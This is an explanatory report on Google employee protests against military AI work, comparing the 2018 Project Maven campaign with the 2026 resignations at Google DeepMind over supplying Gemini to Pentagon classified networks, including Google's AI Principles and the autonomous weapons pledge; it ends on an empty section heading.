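# The Google DeepMind resignations over military AI in 2026 and the Project Maven protests of 2018

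## What were the two disputes about, and who was involved?

In 2018 and again in 2026, Google employees protested against their company selling artificial intelligence to the US military. The 2018 dispute concerned Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) began in 2017 to detect objects in drone footage using machine learning. Thousands of employees objected, and Google let its Maven contract expire without seeking another. The 2026 dispute concerned an agreement, reported in late April, to supply Google's Gemini models to the Pentagon's classified networks for any lawful use. Hundreds of employees signed a letter against it and several resigned, including two Google DeepMind researchers in October, but the agreement remained in force.

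### Google, Google Cloud and Google DeepMind

Google is the largest business owned by its parent company, Alphabet. Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive during both disputes, and by 2026 he ran Alphabet as well. According to Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025, Alphabet had 190,820 employees at the end of that year. Most people know Google through Search, YouTube and Android, which advertising largely pays for. Google Cloud is a separate division that rents out computing power and software, including access to Gemini and about 200 other AI models. Its customers are companies and governments, and some of those governments buy for their armed forces.

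Diane Greene ran Google Cloud in 2018. Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018) described the Maven deal as part of her wider effort to sell cloud services to the US government. She had joined in 2015, planning to stay two years. Vanian's *Google Cloud CEO Diane Greene Is Stepping Down* (2018) reported that Thomas Kurian, a former Oracle executive, would take over in January 2019. Kurian has led the division since.

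Google DeepMind is the laboratory that builds Gemini. Demis Hassabis co-founded its forerunner, DeepMind, in London in 2010, and Google bought the company four years later for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web. Google had another AI research group, Google Brain, which the engineer Jeff Dean had co-founded. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that the two groups would merge under his leadership, and Dean became chief scientist. Both men held those posts when Google made the 2026 agreement. In August 2026, Hassabis became chair, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the running of the laboratory and Dean left to start a company, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

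Google DeepMind builds Google's AI models and Google Cloud sells them, and this division had caused friction well before 2026. TIME reported that nearly 200 Google DeepMind workers signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. TIME described a dispute between a laboratory that had pledged never to work on military technology and a cloud business that sold the laboratory's AI to several governments and militaries. The 2018 dispute had been mostly about a Cloud contract, but by 2026 the product in question was Gemini, which is why Google DeepMind became the centre of the protest.

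### A tool for one task, or a model for many

A company can supply AI to a military by building a tool for a single job. Engineers train a model on examples of the job the customer describes, and the resulting software does little else. Google's software for Maven, for example, picked out objects in video so that analysts did not have to watch every hour of it. Anyone at Google who asked what the tool was for could get a fairly definite answer, though BuzzFeed News' *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project* pointed out that faster video analysis could also improve the targeting of drone strikes.

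A general-purpose model such as Gemini is a different sort of product, because the same model can summarise a report, write software, translate a document or compare a list of possible targets. Gemini runs inside all fifteen Google products with more than half a billion users. Customers direct it by typing requests in ordinary language, and the supplier need not know in advance what they will ask for. The supplier can set limits in the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that block them, or monitor how customers use the system. Each of these measures works only while the supplier keeps it in place and can check on it.

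Some of the staff who objected in 2026 thought the models' generality was itself a danger. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quoted an unnamed Google DeepMind researcher who saw "huge risks" in supplying models that nobody had trained or evaluated for military purposes. The researcher conceded that today's large language models are too slow and too big to run on board something like a drone. But he worried that once companies have supplied general-purpose models with few constraints, they will find it hard to tighten the terms for later, more capable models.

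The kind of product also changes what an employee can refuse. An engineer who disliked Maven could decline to work on it, but Gemini has no separate military part to decline, since any improvement to its reasoning or coding benefits every customer, including the Pentagon. "Suddenly, the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways," the researcher told Nolan. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, one of the two who resigned in October, had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through the electrical grid. Someone in that position who objects to one contract can easily come to object to the whole job.

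### Autonomous weapons, surveillance and classified networks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. A drone whose pilot chooses when to fire is not autonomous in this sense, however much software it carries. It is harder to classify a system in which a model ranks possible targets and an officer approves one every few seconds, because a human has formally decided on each attack but may not have had time to judge any of them. Much of the argument about "human oversight" concerns how much time and information that person must have.

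Critics of AI surveillance worry that a model can assemble existing data into detailed pictures of very many people's lives at once. Location records, purchases and public posts each reveal little on their own, and until recently an investigator needed days or weeks to combine them into a picture of one person's life. Several American laws, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, seem to forbid mass surveillance of citizens. However, legal experts told Nolan that the authorities may lawfully buy commercial data from brokers and feed it to AI systems. If the experts are right, a contract that permits any lawful use also permits this use of AI.

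A classified network is a government computer system for secret material, cut off from the supplier's own systems. When an ordinary customer misuses a model over the internet, the supplier can check the records and close the account. It can't see such records on a classified network, so it must largely take the customer's word for how the model is used. Google was technically ready for this kind of work about a year before the 2026 agreement. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Google Cloud announced in May 2025 that it was authorised to run its "air-gapped" equipment, which needs no internet connection, at the Pentagon's Impact Level 6, the tier for material classified up to secret. Customers could use Gemini there and at the top-secret tier.

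### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of what people do when they think an organisation they belong to, or buy from, is getting worse. They can protest from inside, which Hirschman called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Managers can learn from a protest why people are unhappy, but they can ignore it. Departures are harder to ignore, though managers may have to guess at the cause. Hirschman was most interested in how voice and exit affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty keeps them inside and arguing for longer than they otherwise would.

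Petitions, open letters and private appeals to executives at Google were forms of voice, as is the attempt to form a union. Resignation is exit, but few of the people who resigned in 2026 left without speaking out. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in June, published an essay about his months of lobbying inside the company. Liguori's protest fell somewhere between voice and exit. The day after news of the agreement in April, she began what Biddle calls a personal sick-out, combining sick leave with holiday to stop working. When she resigned in October, she sent her colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human".

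The effect of a protest on an employer depends less on the number of protesters than on how much the employer needs them. Nearly 600 people signed the 2026 letter at first, about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce. A company can lose that many people in a month with little effect, unless they are people it cannot replace. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, argues that Google DeepMind's researchers are such people. She cites their scarce skills, the absence of layoffs in years because the laboratory fears losing staff, and the speed of the technology, which may leave a model out of date by the time a new recruit has learned to work on it. Her sources are Liguori and supporters of the union, who have an interest in rating their own leverage highly.

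Google's spending on staff is better evidence. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites an engineer who said the company had paid some staff large retention and equity bonuses. Google was responding to rival laboratories' offers, not to the protest, but replacing a researcher costs just as much when the reason for leaving is principle rather than money.

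Employee protest puts some pressure on an employer when it reaches customers, recruits or the press, and far more if the protesters stop work. An employer can much more easily wait out a petition whose signatories all keep working. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and that their makers could not withstand a strike, but that no strike was close.

### The two disputes in dates

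- 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- September 2017: Google signs an 18-month contract for work on Project Maven.
- June 2018: Greene tells Cloud staff that Google will not renew the contract. Google publishes its AI Principles, which include a pledge not to build AI for weapons.
- March 2019: The Maven contract lapses.
- April 2023: Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind.
- 2024: Nearly 200 Google DeepMind workers sign a letter against military contracts.
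- February 2025: Google rewrites the AI Principles and drops the pledge on weapons.
- Late April 2026: Press reports reveal Google's agreement to supply Gemini for classified work, and hundreds of employees protest.
- May 2026: The Pentagon names Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks. Google DeepMind staff in London begin a campaign for union recognition.
- June 2026: Turner resigns, as does René Mayrhofer, a director at Google.
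- October 2026: Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigns early in the month. Liguori's last day is 20 October.
- November and December 2026: On 12 November two unions ask the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes over recognition, to open the way to a ballot, a step that Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) relays from WIRED. By 1 December the organisers expect a vote soon.

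In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. It did not cancel the programme or end the contract early, though people often remember that it did. Greene told her staff, "We've always said this was an 18-month contract," according to BuzzFeed News. Work continued for another nine months after she spoke, so the Pentagon got the full term it had signed for. Preventing a renewal was still a real success for the protesters, and Bloomberg also attributed the decision to extensive protests by staff. The Intercept (2018) reported at the time that Google had not committed itself to refusing other military contracts for AI.

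The 2026 resignations are also easy to overstate. Mayrhofer, Turner, Kirsch and Liguori left separately over about four months; *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported Mayrhofer's exit. They were not the only ones. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) mentioned in August that multiple employees had publicly tied their resignations to the agreement, and EconoTimes cites a BBC report in October that others had left or were preparing to leave, without giving a total. Google DeepMind also lost several of its best-known researchers that summer for reasons that had little to do with the Pentagon. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Employees who spoke to Nolan attributed these exits to aggressive poaching, frustration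 at falling behind, and the hope of getting rich on shares in laboratories about to go public.

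## How did employees get Google to give up Project Maven in 2018?

Some of Google's employees began objecting to Project Maven in September 2017, the month the company signed the contract. They argued with managers in private for five months without success. Then the rest of the staff found out about the project, and the press did about a week later. By 1 June 2018, Google had decided not to renew the contract.

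### What Google supplied

The Pentagon's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, started Maven in April 2017 to deal with the backlog, as Gray (2018) recounts in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) first made Google's part public on 6 March 2018. According to the article, the software was meant to detect vehicles and other objects, in as many as 38 categories, in drone video. It also let the Pentagon track individuals as they came and went from different places. Engineers train such a detector on images in which people have marked the objects, and an analyst then looks at whatever it flags in new footage. The Pentagon wanted the software running within six months, and was reportedly using Maven against the Islamic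 State by December 2017.

Google worked for the Pentagon through ECS Federal, a Virginia company that held the contract. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, telling colleagues that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. She expected the news to get out anyway and suggested that Google release it on its own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, was happy to publicise the deal as ordinary cloud business, but urged colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI", according to Quartz. She worried that journalists would decide Google was secretly building AI weapons. Google did not announce the deal.

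When Conger and Cameron asked about the work, a Google spokesperson said the company was providing TensorFlow APIs to help recognise objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is a machine learning library that anyone can download for free, and an API is an interface through which programmers use it. By this account, the Pentagon was getting little that it couldn't have had for free. But Google was also supplying engineers. According to an internal timeline that The Intercept obtained, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product. Google's engineers kept working with the military to improve it, including its user interface. In emails that Gizmodo obtained and Quartz summarised, managers had pitched a more ambitious "Google-earth-like" tool that would let users click on a building to see everything associated with it, and watch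 vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city in close to real time. The emails do not prove that Google built the tool.

Management mainly defended the work as "non-offensive". The software flagged images for a human to review, and a company statement that Gizmodo quoted in May added that it would save lives and spare people tedious work. The defence was accurate in a narrow sense. People familiar with the programme told the Center for Public Integrity that Maven's algorithms tagged types of object and did not select targets or order strikes, but that the tags helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked bidders for help interpreting drone images so that it could better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. If an analyst uses the software to find a lorry and an officer then orders a strike on it, the software has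 contributed to the strike, so staff had good reason not to find "non-offensive" reassuring.

### What the contract was worth

Greene told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In an email the previous September, Black had valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Greene admitted the error on 8 June, a week after the decision not to renew. BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) quotes an internal email in which she wrote that she "did not always have accurate information". She explained that she had not corrected the figure sooner because the correction would have leaked and set off another round of press coverage.

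The widely reported claim that Google expected Maven to bring in $250 million a year rests on an ambiguous sentence. Black wrote, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year," which most naturally means that the Pentagon would spend this much on the whole programme and Google would receive only part of it. The Intercept took the figure to be Google's own expected revenue, and other outlets repeated it. Maven was certainly growing. *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018), a Reuters report carried by Firstpost, gives its initial budget as $70 million, and the Pentagon allocated another $100 million one month after Google's role became public.

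Google's sales team cared at least as much about what Maven might lead to. Black described it as "directly related" to moving the Pentagon onto the cloud, which seems to refer to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, Google did not yet have the certificates it needed to hold secret government data. Black wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification because of Maven, and she called this "priceless".

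### Objections in private

In *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*, Tarnoff (2018) interviewed a campaign organiser with the pseudonym Kim. Kim's is the fullest inside account, but it is partisan. Kim said the first objectors came from Cloud, Google Brain, DeepMind and several other parts of the company. They raised their concerns with Greene and through official channels, where the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed these concerns. By January 2018 at least a dozen teams knew about the project.

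Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin whose team looked after part of Google's cloud infrastructure, was among the employees who heard about Maven early. She told the Internet Health Report (2022) that she learned of it in late 2017 while visiting San Francisco. She told Kowitt (2019), in *Inside Google's Civil War*, that her own work would have enabled later stages of the project. "It was such a betrayal," she said, and she later quit over it.

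Early in 2018, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap" their managers wanted, a feature that would physically separate one customer's computers from the others on a network. National security agencies tend to insist on this, and without it Google would have struggled to win sensitive military contracts. Four current and former employees told BNN Bloomberg that the engineers did not think Google should use its technology to help the government wage war. One of the four said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to the engineers and postponed the feature. Another recalled that the engineers had got its scope reduced.

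Colleagues admired the engineers and called them the "Group of Nine", and the four employees described the group's refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests. But the refusal only delayed the air gap, and Google eventually offered air-gapped equipment. The air gap was not very difficult to build, as BNN Bloomberg noted, so Google could easily have given the job to someone else. The nine also showed colleagues that people could refuse military work at Google and keep their jobs.

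### The letter to Pichai

In late February the objectors gave up on official channels and described Maven in a post on Google's internal social network. Greene replied that the project was strictly non-offensive, and many employees challenged her in the comments. Kim said the strength of the response surprised the people who had written the post, and they helped put together an open letter to Pichai.

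The letter opened with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The Software Ethics Casebook reproduces its two demands, which were that Google cancel Maven and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The signatories also rejected the idea that only the customer is responsible for how it uses a product: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

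About a hundred people signed on the first night, and by Kim's account the total passed a thousand within 24 hours. The company then mishandled its weekly all-hands meeting, which helped the campaign. A woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked what voice employees had besides the question session. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, answered that her voice was being able to ask, and that very few companies would allow it. This was probably true, but most of the audience found it out of touch. Another five or six hundred people signed that day, and a thousand more the day after.

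The letter had 3,100 signatures when the New York Times obtained it in early April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don't want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018). People kept signing for months. Gizmodo counted nearly 4,000 signatures in mid-May, Reuters reported more than 4,600 on 1 June, and both Tarnoff and Kowitt put the final total at nearly 5,000. But 4,000 signatures represented only about 5% of full-time staff, and Google later told Kowitt that its activist employees were a small but vocal group who did not speak for the rest.

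Several groups of employees ran the campaign, with no central committee. One group made sure that somebody asked about Maven at every all-hands meeting, while others logged press coverage, kept a list of people who had resigned, or reconstructed the history of the contract. Another made jokes about Maven every day on the company's internal meme generator, and according to Kim, managers began using the memes to measure how much staff were talking about the project. More than 700 employees joined an online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors. Many of the campaign's supporters came from countries that the US military had damaged, Kim said, and appeals to American national security did not persuade them.

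Management responded with more meetings, holding three two-hour sessions for the American, European and Asian offices that anyone in the company could attend. Some of the speakers Google invited to its debates supported Maven, but Kim remembered the audiences as almost uniformly hostile. An employee who had worked at Google for thirteen years told executives that she no longer trusted them. Fortune (2018), citing Defense One, reported that Greene told staff in April that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work on Maven or similar projects until they were in place. She also said she was sorry that the company had signed the contract without such principles.

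The same Defense One report did her some harm because it quoted a senior defence official who called Maven a "pathfinder" that could lead to more work for Google, while employees had understood it to be a one-off. Kim thought the difference between what executives told staff and what staff read in the press hurt management as much as anything the organisers did.

### Academics and resignations

In May three academics, Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman, wrote a letter supporting the staff. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want to restrict military robots, published it as *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. More than 90 researchers had signed it when it was released, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and 1,179 had signed by 25 June. The signatories included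 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page's doctoral work.

The academics made a more detailed case than the staff had. They argued that Maven would involve Google in targeted killings, including strikes on people the military picks out by their pattern of behaviour in surveillance footage, without knowing of anything they have done. They also expected human review to weaken as commanders came to trust the software and were tempted to cut back on checking. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones, and the academics wrote that it was a short step from there to drones that kill without human supervision. This prediction was about later systems and did not contradict Google's claim that people were checking the flagged images in 2018. The academics asked Google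 to end the contract, keep its users' personal data out of military operations, and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

Kim believed that the letter had a "massive effect" because it gave the campaign the authority of experts, and that it put particular pressure on Li, who was both a Stanford professor and a Google executive. Neither Li nor Google confirmed this.

On 14 May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning, in what it called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Several had written down their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. Some objected to any use of AI in drone warfare, and others were more troubled by how executives had behaved. One told Gizmodo, "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave." Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who left in April after seven years, complained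 to BNN Bloomberg about poor communication over the contract. He thought managers had not expected it to be so controversial.

Sources disagree about how many people resigned, but about a dozen is the better-supported figure. Reuters was told of at least 13 resignations, and Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), a Bloomberg story, reported at least a dozen. Tarnoff wrote that "dozens" resigned. That could be right, since some people may have left without telling a reporter why and the organisers kept a list, but Tarnoff gives no exact number or source.

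On 1 June, at the cloud division's weekly meeting, Greene announced that there would be no follow-on to Maven. The news surprised the organisers. Kim said some had been losing heart because months of campaigning seemed to have achieved little.

### Did the protest cause the decision?

The most direct evidence is what Greene reportedly told her staff. Three people who attended the meeting described it to Gizmodo, and Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reprinted their account. They said Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had made the original decision when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) relayed the same remarks. Anonymous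 employees paraphrased these remarks, and Greene needed to calm her audience. But she had championed the contract, and an executive has little to gain from telling staff that their protests work.

The order of events is also consistent with employee pressure having changed Google's decision. While the objections stayed private, Google carried on with the contract. After thousands had signed the letter, Greene promised that the company would take on no similar work until it had ethical principles, and after the resignations she announced that it would not renew the contract. The Intercept's story on the leaked emails probably did not prompt that decision, although it appeared on 31 May, the day before her announcement. According to Reuters, Pichai had told a staff meeting the week before that guidelines for military contracts would be out "very, very soon", so executives were likely already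 settling the matter when the story ran.

The emails are more useful as evidence of what Google wanted. Greene's own sales team had expected Maven to grow and to help Google win much larger contracts, which suggests that the programme was not simply running its course, even though Greene remarked that it had always been an 18-month contract. Google also still wanted the Pentagon as a customer, since it was pursuing JEDI and did not withdraw from that bid until October. The backlash is the only plausible explanation on record for why Maven in particular had become unattractive.

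Pichai gave a different account. In October 2018 an interviewer asked him whether employees had influenced the decision on JEDI. He replied that their views were an "important input" but that Google did not hold referendums, and that the debate among AI researchers had also mattered, according to Business Insider India's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says employee protests against the company's work* (2018). Kowitt reports that he made a similar point about Maven at a New York Times conference, saying he had listened to the people actually building AI. Pichai could have listened mainly to AI experts and still have been listening to the protesters, because employees of Google Brain and DeepMind had been among the first to object and well-known AI researchers had signed the academics' letter. He also had a reason to play down the protest's influence, since more protests would follow if staff concluded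 that they worked.

Google's $15 million share of Maven was about what Alphabet took in every 75 minutes in 2017, and letting the contract expire broke no commitment to the Pentagon. But Maven had been speeding up Google's security certification, and dropping the programme because staff disliked it could make the Pentagon wary of working with Google again. These drawbacks were real but uncertain, while the damage to morale and reputation was already happening.

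The protest very probably caused Google to drop Maven. The pressure came mostly from lost trust and bad publicity, since a dozen resignations could not have hampered a company of Google's size and the engineers who refused to build the air gap had delayed a different product. But Google gave up little by dropping Maven, so the protesters' success is weak evidence that the same campaign would have made Google drop a contract it badly wanted.

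### Maven after Google

The staff had asked Google to cancel Maven and give up "warfare technology" altogether. Google gave them an end date for the contract and, a week later, the AI Principles, which ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. Kim called the announcement historic but, in the same interview, urged Google to cancel the contract at once, which it did not do.

Google kept some connection with Maven after March 2019. That month The Intercept (2019) published an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work. It would run some of its Maven workloads on Google Cloud, using basic rented computing power and none of Google's AI services. Walker wrote that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement, and that Google was still exploring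 military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care. His email suggests that Google would no longer build the drone software itself but would rent computers to the company that did. That is a narrower change than Fortune (2026) described when it wrote that the revolt had made Google wary of any project for the defence industry.

Palantir, a data analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, became Maven's main supplier. The Pentagon announced a $480 million contract with it for the Maven Smart System in May 2024 and added $795 million a year later. Maven began as a tool for tagging video, but officers now use it to find and choose targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike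 killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says there is no evidence that it was, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

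## What did Google promise about weapons, and what became of the promise?

The AI Principles were Google's best-known promise about weapons, but DeepMind's founders had reportedly secured an earlier one as a condition of selling the laboratory in 2014. A month after the principles came out, several of Google's leading researchers signed a public pledge against autonomous weapons. None of these commitments stopped the 2026 agreement. By then the condition of the sale was no longer in place, Google had removed its ban on weapons from the principles, and keeping the pledge was up to those who had signed it.

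### The condition of DeepMind's sale

Hassabis has said that the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve "military or intelligence purposes" (quoted in Turner, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, a TIME profile (Perrigo, 2025), describes a contract clause ruling out military uses, which Hassabis had insisted on. In the interview behind the profile, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Perrigo told Hassabis that he had signed such a contract and asked whether he had compromised for the chance to build advanced AI. Hassabis said he didn't think so, but he did not dispute that the contract existed.

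This is decent evidence that such a condition existed. Hassabis took part in the sale, and he has little reason to invent a promise that his employer later dropped. But neither side has published the contract, and accounts differ on whether the condition covered intelligence work as well as military work. Outsiders don't know how long it lasted, whether it bound Google Cloud, or who could have enforced it, so they can't tell whether Google broke it, renegotiated it or let it lapse.

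Perrigo writes only that the protection "quietly disappeared" over several corporate restructurings. The 2023 merger with Google Brain may have made it hard to apply anyway, because the merged laboratory built Gemini and it was no longer clear which technology came "out of DeepMind". If the protection was still in force then, the founders would have had to assert it against their own employer.

The founders tried to get other protections too. According to Andreas Kirsch, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google agreed to an independent ethics board, which held one informal meeting in 2015 and then came to nothing. Hassabis later tried to negotiate a separate legal structure for the laboratory, but Pichai refused. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes Hassabis telling his biographer that he had wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, which would work whether or not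 the two sides trusted each other. When that failed, he decided to focus on "creating real trust" with Google's leaders, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up. From then on, the founders' influence over military work depended on persuading Google's leaders.

### The AI Principles of 2018

Google published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018 and called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research, its products and its business decisions. They began with seven objectives, among them that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias and remain under "appropriate human direction and control". A list followed under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". Google undertook not to "design or deploy AI" in four areas:

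1. Technologies that cause overall harm or are likely to. If the risk of harm was material, Google would go ahead only where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
3. Surveillance technologies, if the surveillance breaks "internationally accepted norms".
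4. Technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The clause on overall harm allowed Google to build something dangerous if the benefits were large enough. The clauses on weapons, surveillance and international law had no such exception, so Google had promised not to take on any project they covered, however useful.

The weapons clause depended on what a technology was mainly for. The words "or implementation" extended it to technology designed for a harmless purpose but mainly used to hurt people. "Directly facilitate" extended it beyond the weapon itself, presumably to things like aiming systems, though Google did not explain how direct the help had to be. The surveillance clause was even looser. It ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms, and Google did not name any. Governments routinely spy on one another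 and have never agreed on detailed rules for it, so Google had a lot of freedom to decide what counted.

Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would "actively look for more ways" to help. In the same paragraph, it gave the simplest version of its promise, "we are not developing AI for use in weapons".

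People noticed the loose wording immediately. On the day the principles came out, Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018) quotes Irina Raicu, its director of internet ethics, on technology that a company develops for one purpose and a military adapts for another. She asked what responsibility a developer still has after releasing its product, a question the principles did not clearly answer.

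Google named no outside body to rule on hard cases, so it would interpret the list itself. It had also left itself room to change the list. In the original post, Google said it was willing to adapt as it learned, and by 2024 its *AI Principles*, a PDF of the same rules, ended the list with a warning that it "may evolve".

### How the 2018 rules applied to Maven and to cloud contracts

It isn't obvious whether the list covered Maven, and Google never had to rule formally on the question because it had already decided to give up Maven when it published the list.

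The clause on overall harm would have required Google's managers to weigh Maven's risks against its benefits. They would probably have approved it, since they had been telling everyone that it would save lives.

The weapons clause is a closer call, and a reasonable reviewer could have decided either way. Maven's software was not a weapon, so the question is whether its principal purpose was to "directly facilitate" injury. Google could have argued that the software only flagged objects in video, and that an analyst and then an officer had to act before anyone fired. But the Pentagon had asked bidders for help in targeting bombing strikes, which requires finding the targets first. If an aiming device directly facilitates injury, then software that finds targets comes close to doing so.

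Maven helped the Pentagon watch people come and go, which the surveillance clause seems to rule out. Google could have said that this broke no accepted norm, because armies have always watched their enemies and the laws of war do not forbid it. The clause on international law has a similar gap. The academics who supported the staff in 2018 objected to strikes on people whom the military had picked out by their behaviour. If such strikes are unlawful, Maven may have contributed to unlawful killing, but Google could still have argued that the software's purpose was to sort video, whatever the military did afterwards.

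The list did not clearly bar Maven, but Google interpreted it as doing so at the time. On the day the list was published, a Google representative told The Verge that the company would not have taken on Maven if the principles had already existed. The representative accepted that the rules might permit a "non-offensive" project, but thought Maven was uncomfortably close to what they prohibited.

A general cloud contract is an easier case. Suppose a defence ministry rents storage and computing power from Google, and one of its units uses some of it to plan air strikes. The principal purpose of rented computing is not to injure people, watch them or break international law, so none of those three clauses would apply. Google would count the ministry's payroll and email as benefits when it weighed overall harm. If the contract included no AI, the list would not apply at all. Google followed roughly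 this reasoning in March 2019, when its internal review allowed Maven's new contractor to run some of the work on ordinary Google Cloud servers.

The seventh objective did partly address this. It required Google to consider how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use, and whether Google was supplying general-purpose tools or building something to order. But it did not require Google to refuse work because of these factors.

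Gemini is more like the cloud contract than Maven, because a general-purpose model has no principal purpose beyond answering requests. Google could therefore have argued that even the 2018 rules allowed it to supply Gemini to the Pentagon. The best counterargument relies on the word "implementation" in those rules. If a military unit used its copy of Gemini mainly to choose targets, that copy would be a technology whose main implementation was to facilitate injury. But Google could apply this test only if it knew what the unit was doing, and on a classified network it usually wouldn't know.

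### The pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories called on governments to pass laws against these weapons. Since no such laws existed, they promised in the meantime to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them.

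Turner gives the number of signatories as 5,218. Those from Google include Hassabis, Dean, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, its vice president of research Raia Hadsell, and Jay Yagnik, who leads large parts of Google's AI work. DeepMind signed as an organisation, but Turner does not list Google itself as a signatory.

The pledge covered fewer weapons than the AI Principles did. It would not have covered Maven, for example, because people reviewed what the software found. But it was stricter about the weapons it did cover. Google had promised only not to "design or deploy" AI for weapons, while the signatories promised not to support autonomous weapons in any way, with no exception for cases where the benefits were large.

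Turner thinks that the Google executives who signed the pledge broke it by staying at the company after the 2026 agreement. He argues that they were building the best model they could for a military that wants autonomous weapons, and that Google had given up its power to restrict how the military used the model. He writes that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", rejecting the defence that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it.

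Whether Turner is right depends on how much the word "support" covers. Someone who improves Gemini's reasoning for every customer is not building a weapon, and if any contribution counted as support, the pledge would also have ruled out most basic research in AI. But the signatories chose a broad word, and supplying a model directly to an armed force is a much closer connection than publishing a paper. It is harder to reject Turner's more modest demand that signatories explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold it, or leave.

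Dean left in August 2026, and Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured the pledge. Turner acknowledged that nothing public connects the departure to the Pentagon, and it is hard to see it as a protest. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean said he and his colleagues wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up, and that Google will invest in their new company.

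### Three cloud contracts

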